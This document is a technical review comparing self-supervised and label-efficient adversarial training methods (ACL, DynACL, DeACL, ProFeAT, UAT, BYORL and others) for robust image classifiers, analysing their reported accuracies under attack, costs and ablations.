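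With crops, EMP-SSL had higher clean and robust accuracy than SimCLR and took less time. The two methods differ in their loss as well as the number of views, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more crops. The SimCLR baseline is also weak. It reached 16.81% at 8/255, while Kim and colleagues reported 47.69% for RoCL under the same kind of probe. When each batch was repeated five times in free training, SimCLR rose to 30.84% and EMP-SSL to 34.94%, a much smaller difference.

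The AutoAttack results can't answer this question, because some of them are impossible or appear to be copying errors. EMP-SSL with 16 crops has 23.93% accuracy at 4/255 and 26.57% at 8/255, although every attack allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one. Its CIFAR-100 results under AutoAttack are identical to those under PGD.

The patch results are more useful for understanding augmentation. The encoder is trained only on fixed patches but tested on whole images. For EMP-SSL, patches lowered both clean and robust accuracy, as expected when training and test images differ. For SimCLR, they lowered clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 4/255 but left robust accuracy at 8/255 about the same. Larger patches made SimCLR more robust but less accurate on clean images, the same conflict Luo and colleagues found with ACL.

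### Do the remedies address the same cause?

DynACL and AdvCL both make the attacked training images more like test images. DynACL does this gradually for all views, while AdvCL does it from the start but only for the attacked view. Both also avoid attacks on nearly identical crops from different classes, so their success doesn't show which of the two problems identified by Luo and colleagues matters more. The distribution gap is the more plausible main cause, because strong augmentation measurably enlarges it for the data as a whole, whereas near-identical crops may be rare.

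AIR and multi-crop training leave the strong distortions in place. If AIR corrected the same problem as DynACL, it should help ACL much more than DynACL. This happened on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 AIR added more robustness to DynACL than to ACL, and on STL-10 the gains were almost equal. Using 16 crops gives the network more varied examples without making them resemble test images, except when a crop covers most of the photograph.

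In *ProFeAT*, Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024) take almost the opposite approach to AdvCL. They train a robust student to match the features of a clean teacher. The student receives strongly augmented images, which make the attacks more diverse, while the teacher receives weakly augmented ones, which give the student better targets. They acknowledge that strong augmentation widens the gap between training and test images, but expect it to help the student generalise better. The teacher's weak augmentation is also meant to address the difficulty of adversarial training on heavily distorted images.

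A direct test of the distribution gap would keep ACL's loss, its equal weights and full-strength augmentation on the clean crops, but attack only whole images. It would also omit pseudo-labels and measure accuracy under AutoAttack. AdvCL's comparison of views is close to this test, but it includes pseudo-labels and evaluates only with PGD.

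## Does the robustness need a contrastive loss, or only a good clean teacher?

ACL, DynACL and AdvCL train a network to learn useful features without labels and to resist attacks at the same time. DeACL separates these goals. It first trains an ordinary self-supervised encoder without attacks, then trains a second network, the student, to reproduce that encoder's features under attack. The student needs neither negatives nor strong augmentation, yet it did better than RoCL, ACL and AdvCL under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The contrastive loss may therefore matter only for producing good clean features.

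### How DeACL works

In the first stage, Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18 with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs on unperturbed images. They freeze this clean teacher $f_T$ and use its feature vector for each image as a target in place of a label. In the second stage, the student $f_S$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeACL}}=-\cos\big(f_S(x),f_T(x)\big)-\lambda\cos\big(f_S(x+\delta),f_S(x)\big),\qquad \lambda=2,$$

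where the attack looks for

$$\delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\cos\big(f_S(x+\delta),f_T(x)\big).$$

The first term of the loss pulls the student's clean features towards the teacher's, and the second keeps the student's attacked features close to its own clean ones. Matching the attacked features directly to the teacher's worked less well. The loss has the same structure as TRADES, but uses a feature vector instead of a label and cosine similarity instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. FARE, a method for CLIP's image encoders, uses a similar objective.

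With a linear probe on CIFAR-10, DeACL reached 80.17% clean accuracy, 53.95% under 20-step PGD and 45.31% under AutoAttack. By default, the student starts from the teacher's weights. Starting from random weights instead gave 79.47%, 54.06% and 44.63%, so the teacher contributes mainly through its targets.

The second stage uses settings from supervised adversarial training. The table shows the results when Zhang and colleagues used typical contrastive learning settings instead. Weight decay is a penalty that keeps a network's weights small.

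| Change to the second stage | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.17 | 53.95 | 45.31 |
| Projection head added | 78.80 | 50.60 | 42.48 |
| Negatives added | 72.19 | 39.32 | 34.18 |
| Strong augmentation of clean images only | 74.85 | 45.45 | 34.47 |
| Strong augmentation of attacked images only | 79.93 | 18.36 | 7.62 |
| Weight decay of 0.000001 instead of 0.0005 | 81.88 | 40.45 | 34.77 |

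Adding negatives lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 11 points. The teacher's targets already differ from image to image, so the student is unlikely to collapse to the same output for every image, and pushing images apart only adds a goal that competes with matching the teacher.

The last row complicates the comparison with older methods. RoCL and ACL use the low weight decay, and at that setting DeACL's robustness is more than four points below ACL's 39.13%. At AdvCL's setting of 0.0001, DeACL reached 43.26%, less than a point above AdvCL's 42.57%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might also improve the older methods. They argue that joint training requires a compromise because contrastive learning and adversarial training work best with different settings, but they didn't test ACL with a higher weight decay.

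### What ProFeAT's projection head corrects

A SimCLR teacher learns to recognise views of the same photograph, so its features emphasise whatever helps with that task, and a student that copies them closely picks up the same emphasis. Addepalli and colleagues showed that this can lower accuracy without any attacks, using a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100. Their SimCLR teacher had 70.85% accuracy, but a student trained to match its features had only 64.90%. A supervised teacher of similar accuracy (69.96%) produced a student with 71.73%, so the drop in accuracy seems to come from the SimCLR teacher's task.

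Adding a projection head to the student fixes this. When only the head's output had to match the teacher's features, the student's accuracy rose to 73.14%, above the teacher's. The cosine similarity between the two networks' features fell from 0.94 to 0.19. The student can thus organise its features differently, as long as the head can map them close to the teacher's.

ProFeAT applies a loss like DeACL's to both the features and the output of a projection head, and averages the two. Both networks use the SimCLR teacher's head, which is kept frozen. When the stability term was applied only to the features and the term that matches the teacher only to the head's output, robust accuracy was 1.38%. Giving the stability term a much higher weight made the representation collapse. Perhaps the features of all images became nearly parallel, which would satisfy the stability term, while the head amplified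 the small differences that remained.

The table shows how ProFeAT's components affect accuracy on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy is measured under GAMA, a faster attack with results close to AutoAttack's. The augmentation component applies AutoAugment, a set of strong distortions, to the student's images and mild crops to the teacher's. The modified attack moves the student's features away from both their clean position and the teacher's target.

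| Components added to DeACL | Clean | GAMA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.90 | 24.66 |
| Head | 57.66 | 25.04 |
| Augmentation | 52.83 | 27.13 |
| Head and augmentation | 62.01 | 26.89 |
| Augmentation and modified attack | 55.35 | 27.86 |
| All three | 61.05 | 27.41 |

The head mostly raises clean accuracy, and augmentation mostly raises robustness. The most robust version has no head. This partly reconciles the paper's results with those of DeACL, where a head lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

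Giving the teacher milder images than the student made little difference. The results were 60.76% and 27.21% when both received AutoAugment images, close to those of the full method, and 56.57% and 25.29% when both received mildly cropped ones. Strong augmentation of the student's images therefore helped ProFeAT, although it badly hurt DeACL. One likely reason is that DeACL's test used SimCLR's tight crops, whereas ProFeAT combines AutoAugment with a shift of a few pixels.

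ProFeAT's advantage depends on the size of the network. Addepalli and colleagues trained both methods with the same teachers and measured linear-probe accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | DeACL, clean | DeACL, AutoAttack | ProFeAT, clean | ProFeAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.05 | 48.15 | 81.68 | 47.02 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 83.83 | 48.85 | 87.62 | 51.95 |
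| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 51.53 | 21.91 | 53.47 | 22.61 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.92 | 23.82 | 61.08 | 26.81 |

On CIFAR-10, replacing ResNet-18 with a network four times as large raises DeACL's robust accuracy by less than a point and ProFeAT's by almost five points. With ResNet-18, DeACL is the more robust of the two. Its robust accuracy of 48.15% is nearly three points higher than its developers reported, so retraining the teacher matters about as much as many of the changes to the method.

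### Diverse targets and perturbed weights

Zhang, Tang and Cao (2024), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation*, found that DeACL overfits. A ResNet-34 trained with DeACL on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 75.59% of attacked training images but only 56.55% of attacked test images. Their method, DAQ-SDP, changes the second stage and works with any clean teacher.

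DAQ-SDP uses the teacher to produce targets for strongly augmented images as well as ordinary ones. It creates the strong augmentations with TrivialAugment, which picks an operation and its strength at random. ProFeAT instead uses AutoAugment, whose rules come from a search that used labels, so ProFeAT depends on labels indirectly. The DAQ-SDP student processes four kinds of image, weakly or strongly augmented and clean or attacked, and has separate normalisation layers for each. After training, it keeps only the normalisation layers for weakly augmented, attacked images.

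DAQ-SDP also attacks the student's weights. If $\theta$ is the current weights and $\mu(\theta)$ a small region around them, it looks for

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta'\in\mu(\theta)}\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeACL}}(\theta')$$

and computes the training loss with $\hat\theta$. This favours solutions that still work after a small change in the weights, which earlier work on supervised adversarial training had linked to better robustness on test images. The perturbation starts only after 60 epochs, because it could otherwise disrupt the learning of clean features.

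With a SimCLR teacher and a ResNet-34, DAQ-SDP raised DeACL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.99% to 49.22% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.31% to 23.42% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy rose by about two points on both datasets. The smaller ResNet-18 gained clean accuracy but no robustness under AutoAttack (45.31% and 45.12%), which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity.

Diverse targets and weight perturbation had similar effects on robustness. On CIFAR-100, diverse targets raised accuracy under PGD from 30.68% to 32.11%, weight perturbation alone raised it to 32.37%, and both together raised it to 33.09%. Weight perturbation barely changed clean accuracy, so it seems to make the student more stable without giving it better features. This comparison doesn't include AutoAttack.

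### Clusters instead of feature vectors

A clean encoder can also supply pseudo-labels. K-means groups images with similar features, and adversarial training then treats each group as a class. Luo and colleagues argue that this reduces the mismatch between pretraining and classification, because contrastive pretraining distinguishes individual images while the final classifier distinguishes classes.

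In addition to using a contrastive loss, AdvCL learns to predict pseudo-labels, which Fan and colleagues get by clustering the features of a separate encoder that they pretrained on ImageNet with contrastive learning. The pseudo-labels raised robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 by only about 1.6 points (48.89% to 50.45%), even though the separate encoder had learned from many more images than CIFAR-10 contains.

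In the short extra stage of DynACL++, the network can act as its own clean teacher because it has two sets of normalisation layers, so it needs no separate encoder. Luo and colleagues cluster the features produced with the clean set and train a linear classifier to predict the clusters. They then adversarially train the whole network, using the cluster assignments as pseudo-labels.

This stage alone raised ACL's AutoAttack accuracy from 37.62% to 43.24%, closing about two thirds of the gap to the paper's supervised network. ACL's clean features evidently contained class information that its contrastive loss had not turned into robustness. DynACL gained only about 1.5 points. But the stage changes both the training loss and the targets, so these figures don't isolate the value of the pseudo-labels.

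### What the methods cost

Zhang and colleagues attribute DeACL's speed to training in separate stages. Self-supervised learning needs perhaps 10 times as many epochs as supervised learning, and an epoch of adversarial training takes perhaps 7 times as long as an ordinary one. Joint training takes about 70 times as long as ordinary supervised training because the two factors multiply, whereas in separate stages they add, for a factor of about 17.

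The table compares Addepalli and colleagues' count of forward or backward passes over the training set with the GPU time reported in the DeACL paper.

| Method | Passes | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES (supervised) | 1,210 | – |
| RoCL | 6,000 | 3.18 |
| ACL | 12,000 | 2.65 |
| AdvCL | 13,000 | 12.60 |
| DeACL | 1,700 | 0.45 |
| ProFeAT | 1,800 | – |

The count includes 1,000 passes for training the teacher, one per epoch, although SimCLR processes two views of each image. Counting both views would bring DeACL's total to 2,700 passes, still less than a quarter of ACL's. Anyone who already has a suitable clean encoder can skip training the teacher.

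Luo and colleagues measured training times of 32.7 hours for ACL, 105.0 for AdvCL and 29.4 for DynACL. DynACL's schedule probably doesn't explain the time it saves, since the schedule doesn't reduce the number of attack steps. In *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the schedule without DynACL's other changes and measured 42.9 hours, compared with 42.8 for ACL and 5.2 for supervised adversarial training.

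Their own way of saving time is to train on a small part of the data, called a coreset. The method measures how far an attack moves the projected features of a small unlabelled validation set $U$, and calls this distance the representational divergence, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}}$. It then looks for training batches that reduce the divergence. The score of a batch $B$ is approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}}(U)\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACL}}(B),$$

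where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The score is high when a training step on the batch would also make the validation images more stable. The program picks the best batch, updates a copy of the weights and repeats until it has the required share of the data. On CIFAR-10, training uses all images for the first 100 epochs, and the program then chooses a new coreset every 20 epochs.

Xu and colleagues prove that this greedy search reaches a fraction $1-e^{-1/(2\sigma-1)}$ of the best possible value of an adjusted objective, where $\sigma$ grows with the amount of data. At $\sigma=100$ the fraction is about 0.5%, so the experiments are better evidence of how well the search works than the guarantee is. On STL-10, ACL took 74.4 hours with all the images and reached 33.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the 20% of images chosen by the search, it took 22.6 hours and reached 30.09%, compared with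 27.09% for a random 20%.

The saving also made ACL practical on ImageNet, at a reduced resolution of 32 × 32 pixels. Training a large network on 5% of the images took 111.8 hours, compared with an estimated 650.2 hours for the full set. With a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, the encoder reached 22.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained on random subsets reached 15.89%. Xu and colleagues never ran the full training, so it is unknown how much robustness was lost by using only 5% of the images.

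### Which ingredient produces the robustness?

The attack term is necessary. Addepalli and colleagues' SimCLR teacher had no robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, so the student must have acquired its robustness in the adversarial stage. The attack's exact objective matters much less. Eight versions of ProFeAT's attack, using different combinations of distances, gave robust accuracies between 26.62% and 27.44% under GAMA.

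The quality of the target determines how much robustness the attack term can produce. When Addepalli and colleagues trained the teacher for longer, its students became more robust, even though their adversarial training was the same.

| Teacher's epochs | Teacher, clean | Student, clean | Student, GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.73 | 49.37 | 20.86 |
| 200 | 65.43 | 56.16 | 24.15 |
| 500 | 69.27 | 59.62 | 26.75 |
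| 1,000 | 70.85 | 61.05 | 27.41 |

The students also started from their teachers' weights, but DeACL's experiment with random weights suggests that this contributed little. Properties of the teacher other than clean accuracy also matter. A Barlow Twins teacher with 67.74% clean accuracy produced a student with 24.48% robust accuracy, while a SimCLR teacher with 67.98% produced one with 26.13%. Barlow Twins was also the weakest of the five kinds of teacher in the DeACL paper.

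Neither stage of DeACL needs negative examples. A BYOL teacher gave 44.14% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point less than a SimCLR teacher, and with a ResNet-34 the difference was a third of a point. BYOL had almost no robustness when Kim, Ha and colleagues pretrained it with untargeted attacks, but its features are evidently good enough for robust training as a fixed target.

These results don't rule out a role for instance discrimination in a broader sense, because all the self-supervised teachers in these comparisons learned by matching views of individual images. Targets closer to the final task may work better. When Addepalli and colleagues used a supervised TRADES network as the teacher, without a projection head, the student reached 27.17% under GAMA, compared with 24.63% with a SimCLR teacher whose clean accuracy was 11 points higher. But the TRADES teacher had learned from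 labels and was also already robust. A supervised teacher trained without attacks would separate these effects, but Addepalli and colleagues used one only to train students that were not meant to be robust.

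## Does label-free training match supervised adversarial training?

On CIFAR-10, the best label-free encoders are about as robust as a network from ordinary supervised adversarial training, but on CIFAR-100 they are less robust. On STL-10 they are much more robust, probably because they can learn from unlabeled images, which supervised training can't use.

Luo and colleagues provide the most uniform comparison. They put a linear classifier, trained on clean labelled images, on top of each ResNet-18 encoder and attacked the combined model with AutoAttack. DynACL weakens its augmentations during training, and DynACL++ adds a short stage of adversarial training on pseudo-labels. AdvCL appears twice because its original version takes pseudo-labels from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. All figures are accuracies in percent.

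| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | STL-10, clean | STL-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.35 | 46.23 | 58.98 | 23.27 | 49.38 | 29.21 |
| RoCL | 77.90 | 26.12 | 42.93 | 8.72 | 78.19 | 26.51 |
| ACL | 79.32 | 37.62 | 45.34 | 15.68 | 71.21 | 33.24 |
| AdvCL, without ImageNet | 73.23 | 37.46 | 37.58 | 15.45 | 72.11 | 45.26 |
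| AdvCL, with ImageNet | 80.85 | 42.57 | 48.34 | 19.78 | – | – |
| DynACL | 77.41 | 45.04 | 45.73 | 19.25 | 69.67 | 46.59 |
| DynACL++ | 79.81 | 46.46 | 52.26 | 20.05 | 70.93 | 47.21 |

Luo and colleagues present the CIFAR-10 result as the first time a label-free method has outperformed supervised adversarial training. Their method, DynACL++, leads by 0.23 points, or 23 of the 10,000 test images. Sampling error on a test set of that size is about half a point, so this is a tie. DynACL++ is also 4.5 points less accurate on clean images than the supervised network. On CIFAR-100, it trails by 3.2 points under attack and 6.7 points on clean images.

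### How strong is the supervised baseline?

On CIFAR-10, the answer depends on whose supervised network is the baseline. In the linear-probe test by Fan and colleagues, the supervised ResNet-18 reached 42.22% under AutoAttack, just below AdvCL's 42.57%. Luo and colleagues trained theirs with settings that an earlier study had carefully tuned, and it reached 46.23%, almost four points above that AdvCL result.

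Even the stronger baseline understates what supervised training can do, because it uses the original PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, whereas the last stage of DynACL++ uses the TRADES loss. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) compared two supervised 34-layer Wide ResNets under MultiTargeted, a strong attack that tries each wrong class as a target. PGD training gave 47.10% accuracy and TRADES gave 52.58%. A supervised ResNet-18 trained with TRADES would therefore be a fairer comparison for DynACL++.

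Label-free methods have also improved. 3SAT reached 49.73% accuracy under AutoAttack with a linear probe, 3.5 points above Luo and colleagues' supervised network. But the best supervised ResNet-18 cited in the 3SAT paper reached 55.54%. The gap is smaller on a larger network. ProFeAT's Wide ResNet reached 51.95% under AutoAttack and 87.62% on clean images, while the TRADES network in Uesato and colleagues' test reached 52.58% under MultiTargeted and 84.92% on clean images. Different groups tested these two networks with different attacks, so the figures can't establish which is better.

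### Did both sides train on the same STL-10 images?

STL-10 has 5,000 labelled training images and another 100,000 without labels. Supervised adversarial training can use only the labelled ones, while label-free pretraining can use all of them. Luo and colleagues don't state which images each method received.

The clean accuracies suggest that the label-free methods had more data. RoCL's clean accuracy is far below the supervised network's on both CIFAR datasets but 29 points above it on STL-10. If the label-free methods used the additional images, DynACL++'s 18-point lead under attack comes mostly from having more data. That would still be a practical advantage, since people use these methods to learn from unlabelled images. But supervised training could also use such images if another classifier labelled them first, and the table includes no method that does this.

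Fan and colleagues' transfer experiment compares the methods on more equal amounts of data. They pretrained each encoder on CIFAR-10, using labels only for the supervised one, and then fitted a classifier for STL-10. AdvCL also benefited somewhat from its ImageNet pseudo-labels. The table shows accuracy in percent under AutoAttack.

| Pretraining on CIFAR-10 | STL-10, linear probe | STL-10, adversarial full fine-tuning |
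|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 22.26 | 33.10 |
| RoCL | 18.65 | 29.40 |
| ACL | 25.29 | 32.50 |
| AdvCL | 25.74 | 34.70 |

The largest lead of label-free training over supervised training is now 3.5 points. The supervised network also benefits from more images. After pretraining on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuning on STL-10, it was almost four points more robust than Luo and colleagues' network, which was trained only on STL-10. The two groups' training procedures may differ in other ways, though.

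When Fan and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead, ACL scored 21.75% under the linear probe, compared with 19.54% for the supervised encoder. After full fine-tuning, ACL was half a point behind.

### Does the result change after fine-tuning?

Label-free pretraining compares better with the supervised baseline when the encoder is later fine-tuned with labels. Luo and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 encoders under three protocols, again with AutoAttack.

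| Pretraining | Linear probe | Adversarial linear probe | Adversarial full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23 | 47.00 | 48.96 |
| RoCL | 26.12 | 29.69 | 45.02 |
| ACL | 37.62 | 40.91 | 49.46 |
| AdvCL, without ImageNet | 37.46 | 37.28 | 48.58 |
| AdvCL, with ImageNet | 42.57 | 42.54 | 49.97 |
| DynACL | 45.04 | 45.72 | 50.54 |
| DynACL++ | 46.46 | 47.95 | 50.31 |

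After full fine-tuning, DynACL is 1.6 points ahead of the network that started from supervised weights. ACL is half a point ahead, although its frozen encoder was almost nine points behind. One possible reason is that the supervised encoder has already learned from the labels, so training on them again adds less.

DynACL++ loses its small lead over DynACL after fine-tuning, probably because true labels make its extra stage of training on pseudo-labels unnecessary.

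The fine-tuning procedure may account for part of DynACL's lead. When Luo and colleagues built the attacks for DynACL and DynACL++, they passed the clean images through the clean set of normalisation layers. They didn't do this for the other methods, so the fine-tuning differed as well as the starting weights.

The comparison again depends on the supervised baseline. RoCL scores four points below supervised pretraining in this table, but it scored 1.7 points above it in Fan and colleagues' experiments, where the supervised network reached only 46.19%.

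### Using pseudo-labels instead of label-free pretraining

A developer with some labelled images and many unlabelled ones can also train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, use its predictions as pseudo-labels for the rest, and then run adversarial training on all the images. Uesato and colleagues developed this method independently of Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), who call it robust self-training in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*.

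Uesato and colleagues explain why this should work by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x'),f(x)\big).$$

The first part is the error on clean images, and only this part needs labels. The second, which they call the smoothness loss, measures how often an attack changes the network's answer, whether or not that answer was right. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean error of about 13% and an error under attack of about 54%, so most of its mistakes under attack come from the second part.

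Their method, unsupervised adversarial training (UAT), has two versions. UAT-FT uses fixed pseudo-labels from the ordinary classifier:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(\hat y(x),\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big).$$

UAT-OT replaces the pseudo-label $\hat y(x)$ with the network's own current prediction for the clean image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OT}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big),$$

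where $\hat\theta$ is a copy of the weights that the program treats as constant. This is close to the penalty in TRADES. UAT++ combines both losses and did better than either alone.

With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the best supervised method reached 32.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images and training with UAT++ raised this to 54.1%, while supervised training with the true labels for all 36,000 images gave 55.5%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the corresponding figures were 66.0%, 84.4% and 86.2%.

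The pseudo-labels therefore gave about 94% of the gain from true labels on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN. The paper's figure of more than 97% for both seems to be the ratio of the final accuracies (54.1 to 55.5 for CIFAR-10), not the share of the gain.

Carmon and colleagues also found that true labels add little over pseudo-labels on SVHN. Adversarial training on 73,000 labelled images gave 75.3% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. With another 531,000 images, robust accuracy rose to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels.

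### How many wrong pseudo-labels can training tolerate?

Uesato and colleagues raised the number of CIFAR-10 images used to train their ordinary classifier from 500 to 20,000, which lowered the share of wrong pseudo-labels from 48% to 7%. Robust accuracy differed little between error rates of 7% and 23%. Even at 48%, UAT-FT's robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than that of supervised training without the unlabelled images. They also replaced pseudo-labels with wrong classes at random, and mislabelling half the images this way reduced robust accuracy by less than ten points.

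Ordinary training without attacks was much more sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels. Its clean accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each additional percentage point of them. This fits Uesato and colleagues' explanation that a network can't learn what an image shows from a wrong label, but can still learn to give the same answer before and after an attack.

### What additional images and larger networks contribute

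Both groups also added new images to the full labelled CIFAR-10 training set. The images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered through web searches that includes the images later hand-labelled to make CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 that resembled the CIFAR-10 classes. Their network reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% under their strongest PGD attack, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for TRADES. With 100,000 additional images, the improvement was about half as large. Training on the same 500,000 images without attacks gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robust accuracy, so the images improve robustness only if adversarial training uses them.

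In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the gain from adding 200,000 images depended on the attack. Compared with TRADES, robust accuracy rose from 57.11% to 62.18% under the 20-step attack, but only from 52.58% to 53.35% under the MultiTargeted attack. With the same images, a network about three times as deep reached 56.30% under MultiTargeted.

Adding more images didn't always help. When Uesato and colleagues increased their set from 200,000 to 500,000 images, accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack fell to 48.99%. They attribute the drop to images that didn't belong to any CIFAR-10 class. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a 1.83-point gain from the same increase with a different selection of images. Its 500,000 images also gave 0.71 points more than Carmon and colleagues' set. It reports that even small changes in how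 a classifier selects and labels the images can noticeably affect robustness.

These results show why the top entries on a leaderboard such as RobustBench are a poor comparison for the ResNet-18s in the first table. Those entries can use much larger networks and hundreds of thousands of additional images, so a gap between them and DynACL++ wouldn't isolate the effect of the missing labels.

### What happens with only 500 labels?

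Pseudo-labelling needs an ordinary classifier that is at least moderately accurate. In the few-label experiment by Jiang and colleagues, UAT++, which used no pretraining, had a robust accuracy under PGD of 50.43% with 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels but only 30.46% with 1%, or 500 images. Training that started from ACL's weights still reached 50.67% with 1% of the labels.

Uesato and colleagues' tests with wrong pseudo-labels help explain the difference. Without pretraining, about 62% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, more than the highest error rate they tested. With ACL, 13% were wrong, which is within the range where errors did little harm in those tests.

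Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with AutoAttack. With 1% of the labels, ACL reached 45.65% and DynACL++ reached 46.95%, compared with 46.23% for their supervised network with all the labels. So 500 labels were enough to match the supervised network's robustness, though DynACL++'s clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower. Luo and colleagues have no AutoAttack result for UAT++ because they copied its PGD figures from Jiang and colleagues. With 10% of the labels, DynACL++ improved to 48.56%, while ACL barely changed, at 45.47%.

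### BYORL, a robust form of BYOL

Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, avoid pseudo-labels altogether. Their method, BYORL, adds an attack to BYOL, in which an online network learns to predict the output of a slowly changing target network. If $v$ and $v'$ are two augmented views of an image, $q_\theta(v)$ the online prediction and $z_\xi(v')$ the target's output, BYORL looks for the perturbation

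$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\cos\big(q_\theta(v+\delta),\,z_\xi(v')\big)$$

and trains the online network to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BYORL}}=2-2\cos\big(q_\theta(v+\delta^{*}),\,z_\xi(v')\big).$$

The program then swaps the two views, computes the same loss again and adds the results. Attacked images go only through the online network. When Gowal and colleagues attacked the target network's input instead, training was less stable, which they attribute to a mismatch in the batch normalisation statistics. They also tried pulling the online network's predictions for clean and attacked images together. This made collapse more likely, since attacks can't change the output of a network that gives every image the same output.

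BYORL needs an unusually strong attack during training. The table shows how the number of PGD steps affected a double-width ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues measured robust accuracy with a combination of attacks from AutoAttack and MultiTargeted.

| PGD steps in pretraining | Robust, 8/255 | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 | 85.26 |
| 10 | 37.88 | 81.44 |
| 20 | 42.58 | 80.29 |
| 40 | 43.41 | 79.60 |

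BYORL has almost no robustness when trained with five attack steps, although five are enough for ACL. This helps explain why Kim, Ha and colleagues measured only 0.01% accuracy under AutoAttack for their own version of BYORL. Their targeted attack greatly improved the result, but the table shows that a strong enough untargeted attack can also work. By default, Gowal and colleagues used 40 steps of a version of PGD that adapts its step size. Training this network took about 19 hours on 32 cores of TPUs, Google's machine-learning processors.

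### BYORL with few labels

The 500-label result that attracted the most attention is for perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 128/255, about 0.5. Using only CIFAR-10 images, BYORL reached 65.43% robust accuracy with 500 labels, while a supervised network that used every label reached 69.24%. When Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images from Carmon and colleagues and doubled the network's width, BYORL reached 75.50%, still with 500 labels. The best published result at the time, which used all the labels, was 72.91%. Training BYORL's classifier on all the labels raised its accuracy only to 77.61%.

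BYORL's record therefore depended on a wide network and ten times as many unlabelled images as CIFAR-10's training set contains. Without them, its result with 500 labels was slightly below the state of the art.

BYORL did less well with the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, reaching 52.75% with all the labels, the 500,000 additional images and the wider network. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison with UAT-FT, which used the same architectures and data, BYORL was up to twice as accurate under attack when labels were scarce, but a few points less accurate when they were plentiful. Across their experiments, BYORL with 1% of the labels did at least as well as pseudo-labelling with 10% to 20%.

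BYORL's robust accuracy stopped improving at about 5% of the labels. Its encoder is frozen when the labels are used, so additional labels can't make the features more robust. They train only a linear classifier, which has few weights to learn. Pseudo-labelling trains the whole network, so it can benefit from every additional label, which could explain why it overtakes BYORL.

### Transfer to other classes and to ImageNet

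Features learned without labels have a clearer advantage when the new task has different classes. Gowal and colleagues froze encoders trained on CIFAR-10, then adversarially trained linear classifiers on top of them for STL-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives robust accuracy in percent when the classifiers are trained with all the labels of the new dataset.

| Encoder | STL-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | STL-10, Euclidean 128/255 | CIFAR-100, Euclidean 128/255 |
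|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYORL | 37.28 | 14.82 | 57.88 | 28.24 |
| UAT-FT | 37.79 | 7.21 | 53.23 | 14.43 |

When transferred to CIFAR-100, BYORL's features give about twice the robust accuracy of UAT-FT's. On STL-10, the two are level under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and BYORL leads by less than five points under $\ell_2$ attacks. Nine of STL-10's ten classes also appear in CIFAR-10, so an encoder trained to tell those classes apart is still useful there, but CIFAR-100 requires distinctions it wasn't trained to make. BYORL's transferred features were still much less robust than networks trained directly on CIFAR-100.

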